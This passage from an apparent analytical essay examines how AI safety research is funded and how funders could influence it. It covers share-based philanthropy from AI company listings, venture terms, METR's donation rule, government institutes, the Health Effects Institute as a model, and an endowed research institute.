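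Much more money could come from the same source. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would mean about $37 billion in donations, which Berger rounds to $40 billion and compares to four or five Gates Foundations. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That does not yet describe existing grants, since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, but it could well become true.

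Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund. WFTV reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring. Much of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is also in company stock, a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, which reports that some nonprofit leaders doubt the foundation is independent of the company.

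Suppose a theorist funded by such donors proved that a common training method was unreliable, and Anthropic's shares fell by 1 per cent. The founders' pledge would lose $1.12 billion, seven times the value of Resolution's grant. Even if nobody threatened the theorist, her colleagues could see that her proof had reduced the money available for their field. Donors could weaken this link by selling their shares soon after the restrictions end and investing the proceeds elsewhere. A researcher would also find it harder to offend thousands of employees who choose separately than one foundation, though many of those employees may ask Coefficient or a similar adviser where to give.

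### Investors

Investors pay for research in the hope of owning something valuable later. Singh reports that the 29 new research companies The Economist counted had raised $23 billion, an average of nearly $800 million each. The money is unevenly spread. Nvidia put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence, bringing that company's reported total to $8 billion, while Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion. The latter, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, already offers a product that lets other developers customise AI models.

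Venture investors usually buy preferred shares. These often come with a board seat or a veto over selling the company, and with a right to recover their money before founders and staff receive anything. Safe Superintelligence has not published its terms. Under ordinary terms, if investors paid $8 billion for a quarter of a company that later sold for $10 billion, they would take back their $8 billion and leave $2 billion for everyone else. They would do better by taking a quarter of the price only if it exceeded $32 billion. The founders and staff of such a company gain little from a modest success, so they have reason to prefer research that might make the company enormously valuable. As shareholders, they would gain very little from a proof that can't be sold because anyone can use it.

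Venture funds also create time pressure, because they commonly promise to return money to their backers within about ten years. Sutskever estimates that a system that learns as well as a person is five to 20 years away, and most of that range falls after a ten-year fund would have closed. Investors can decline to invest again until a company has a product, so they seldom need to order it to release one.

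Investors can also have interests outside the company they fund. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading AI developers and would lose sales if a company it backs persuaded others to stop training larger models. But Sutskever had already said publicly that AI companies relied too heavily on making models larger, and Nvidia still invested in his company. For now, the investment looks more like a way to prepare for several possible outcomes than an attempt to control his research.

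### Company gifts and METR's rule

An AI company that funds a research group directly can decide each year whether it liked the results enough to continue, and the group's staff know this. A pooled fund weakens the company's influence because the company pays into a shared budget and other people choose the projects.

The Alignment Project has several funders. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, of which OpenAI's gift of £5.6 million is about a fifth. Microsoft and an Australian public body have also joined since the project launched in July 2025. If OpenAI withdrew, the project would have to fund fewer people but could carry on.

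The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability, and chose 101 for a second stage. They helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. The institute's staff therefore had more influence over the questions than any company did. Judging proposals by whether someone can act on the results could count against a slow theoretical project, but the winners don't suggest a strong effect. One grant supports economists, including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, who will study how rules and incentives might control AI. Another supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict.

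Bengio's LawZero also won a grant, so it can receive money from a fund that the largest AI companies contribute to, but none of them can cancel its project. That is a useful precedent, although the sums are small. The coalition raised £27 million in total, or about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift. Coefficient alone gave Resolution more than four times as much.

METR has stricter rules because it judges particular companies. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It added that it has usually been stricter in practice and has turned down donations. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI developers. Some other safety nonprofits have published no policy on donations from AI companies' employees.

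METR's rule leaves some difficult cases. METR accepts free use of the companies' models for testing, which would be expensive to replace. And as Bass's complaint shows, a donor may not work at Anthropic but own many of its shares. Banning every donor who owns shares would be impractical now that anyone can buy them, because a foundation that invests in the whole stock market will own some. METR could instead publish roughly how much of each major donor's wealth depends on the companies METR examines.

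### Governments

Public money doesn't depend on share prices, but politicians can change what it funds. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's new remit was to work with companies on voluntary standards, test AI for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and oppose burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

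The institute had a budget of about $10 million and was less than two years old when a new administration changed its name and priorities. It continued testing for dangerous abilities, so *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) goes too far in describing this as a complete change of mission from safety to deregulation. Still, the episode shows how exposed such a body is to a change of administration. The new remit also has no obvious place for someone working on a general theory of how models learn.

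Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, thinks something similar happened to the British institute. In February 2025 the UK government changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers on those subjects lost a possible place to work. But the institute launched the Alignment Project five months later, so foundational work on alignment did well after the change. A political decision can clearly redirect a state institute, but the British case doesn't show that theorists always lose support as a result.

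State institutes also struggle to keep good people. Berger told Smith that this is one reason philanthropists need to develop experts outside government whom regulators could later hire. In the other direction, Irving and his colleagues moved from the British institute to Resolution, which pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute has studied how air pollution affects people since 1980, with funding from two groups that distrust each other. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the makers of vehicles and engines normally each pay about half of its core budget. Before the institute existed, regulators and carmakers could dismiss each other's studies as biased, which is harder to do with a study that both have paid for.

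The sponsors may say what they would like to know, but a committee of independent scientists selects and oversees the research. A separate committee, whose members had no part in selecting the study, reviews the final report, because scientists who have spent three years supporting a project may be too attached to it to judge it well. The institute then publishes the report with the reviewers' commentary, whether or not the sponsors like the results.

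In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on fine particles in the air, relying heavily on two studies of death rates. In one, Harvard researchers had found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted of six cities than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent check.

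The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team compared the data with the original records, repeated the calculations and tried many other statistical models. In 2000 it put the difference at 28 per cent and broadly confirmed both studies. It also found complications, including a stronger effect among people with less education. The main result supported tighter limits on pollution, which engine makers did not want, but they kept paying their half.

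The institute's own research underwent a similar check soon afterwards. In 2002 Johns Hopkins scientists funded by the institute discovered that the default settings of a statistics program had distorted their estimate of how particles affect daily deaths. They had reported a 0.41 per cent rise in deaths for each extra ten micrograms of particles per cubic metre. The corrected figure was 0.27 per cent, and another method gave 0.21 per cent. The institute published the revised results along with an expert review of similar studies.

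An AI version could take half its money from developers and half from a government, with one committee choosing projects and another reviewing them. It would work less well if both sponsors wanted the same thing. The EPA and the carmakers watched each other because one wanted to regulate and the other feared regulation, whereas a government determined to win a race in AI may be as impatient as the companies. Carmakers also had a reason to pay for evidence they could trust, because they knew the EPA would set limits with or without good evidence. American AI companies face much less regulation. They can also keep researchers away from their models, whereas anyone can measure the air in a city.

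### An endowed institute

Wallsten proposes an institute that would not depend on annual funding decisions. Donors would give it an endowment they could never take back, large enough to support about 14 scholars on roughly $12 million a year. At a common spending rate of 4 per cent a year, the initial endowment would need to be $300 million. Wallsten wants the institute to study how governments and companies should handle AI, not how to make models safe, and argues that it would need neither compute nor access to models.

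Wallsten would give his institute its own board because rich donors can't protect a research group from the university that hosts it. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute received several million pounds a year, mostly from philanthropists, but the university closed it in 2024. Wallsten thinks an interdisciplinary centre with outside money and a high public profile did not fit a system built for departments and degrees. He would also put the new institute well away from Washington and Brussels and let scholars choose their own questions. One of his models is the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, which has operated since 1984. Companies pay for access to its ideas, under rules that prevent them from directing the science.

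A donor can still influence an endowed institute at the start by choosing its first board and writing its mandate. Wallsten considers this the most lasting influence. A donor can also keep some influence after an irrevocable gift if the recipient will need more money. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. The trust was meant to be spent, and in 2022 Meta added another $150 million. It could have refused to provide that second sum, even though it couldn't take back the first.

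The opposite danger is that nobody can correct an institute that wastes its freedom. Wallsten notes that RAND, the research organisation that shaped American nuclear strategy, had great influence without democratic oversight and made serious mistakes over Vietnam. He suggests that outsiders with no stake in the new institute should review it, and that its founders should redesign or abandon it if it has not informed any decision within five years. That deadline is reasonable for policy research but would be harsh for theory, given how long undirected research took to prove useful in TRACES.

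### Terms that any funder could offer

A funder can give researchers more security without creating a new institution, starting with longer grants. Suppose a researcher begins a two-year project at a random point in a three-year grant. She has a one in three chance of finishing before the grant comes up for renewal. With a five-year grant, the chance is three in five. A rolling grant, in which the funder gives at least two years' notice before stopping, would always let her finish.

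A nonprofit can also limit the share of its income that comes from any one donor, but this may cost it a lot of money. If no donor may provide more than a third of a group's income and its smaller donors give $10 million a year, the largest can give only $5 million. The group would have to refuse anything more, even with no conditions attached. Resolution could not have begun with one funder and $160 million under such a rule.

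Caps also rely on donors being independent of each other. If four equal donors each have a 20 per cent chance of stopping next year, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all four stop is 0.16 per cent. If all four made their money from Anthropic's shares and would stop only if the price collapsed, the chance is 20 per cent. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Coefficient and the charity adviser GiveWell, which it calls the movement's two largest funders, are now exposed to the same volatile source of money. A better cap would limit the share of a group's income that comes from any one company's stock, whoever gives it.

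Freedom to publish costs a funder the least money. A grant agreement can let the funder read a paper 30 days early and point out errors or dangerous details, while the researchers decide what to publish. This protects finished papers but not papers that researchers never start because they are worried about renewal, so it works best together with a long grant.

The table shows who usually has each power under each arrangement, with a protected team inside a company included for comparison. The terms of a particular grant or contract can change this.

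| Arrangement | Who can cut the money | Who chooses the questions | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected team in a company | Company leaders | Largely the team | Company leaders |
| Nonprofit with one large donor, such as Resolution | The donor, when the grant ends or its conditions aren't met | The nonprofit's directors, with an eye on renewal | The nonprofit |
| Research-first company, such as Safe Superintelligence | Investors, by refusing to invest again | Founders | Founders |
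| Pooled fund, such as the Alignment Project | Each contributor, but only its own share | Researchers propose, fund staff and reviewers select | Usually no contributor |
| State institute | Government and legislature | Government sets the remit, staff choose within it | Government |
| Health Effects Institute | Either sponsor, for about half | Independent research committee | Neither sponsor |
| Endowed institute, as Wallsten proposes | Nobody, once the donors have paid | Individual scholars | The institute |

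The endowed institute has the best protection in every column, but that protection is expensive. At Wallsten's cost of about $860,000 a year for each scholar, Resolution's $108 million could support five people indefinitely if it spent 4 per cent a year, or 42 people if it spent everything over three years. The five would need about 25 years to put in as much working time as the 42 would in three. A donor who expects superintelligence within ten years should therefore prefer to spend the money now and accept that the researchers will soon have to ask someone for more.
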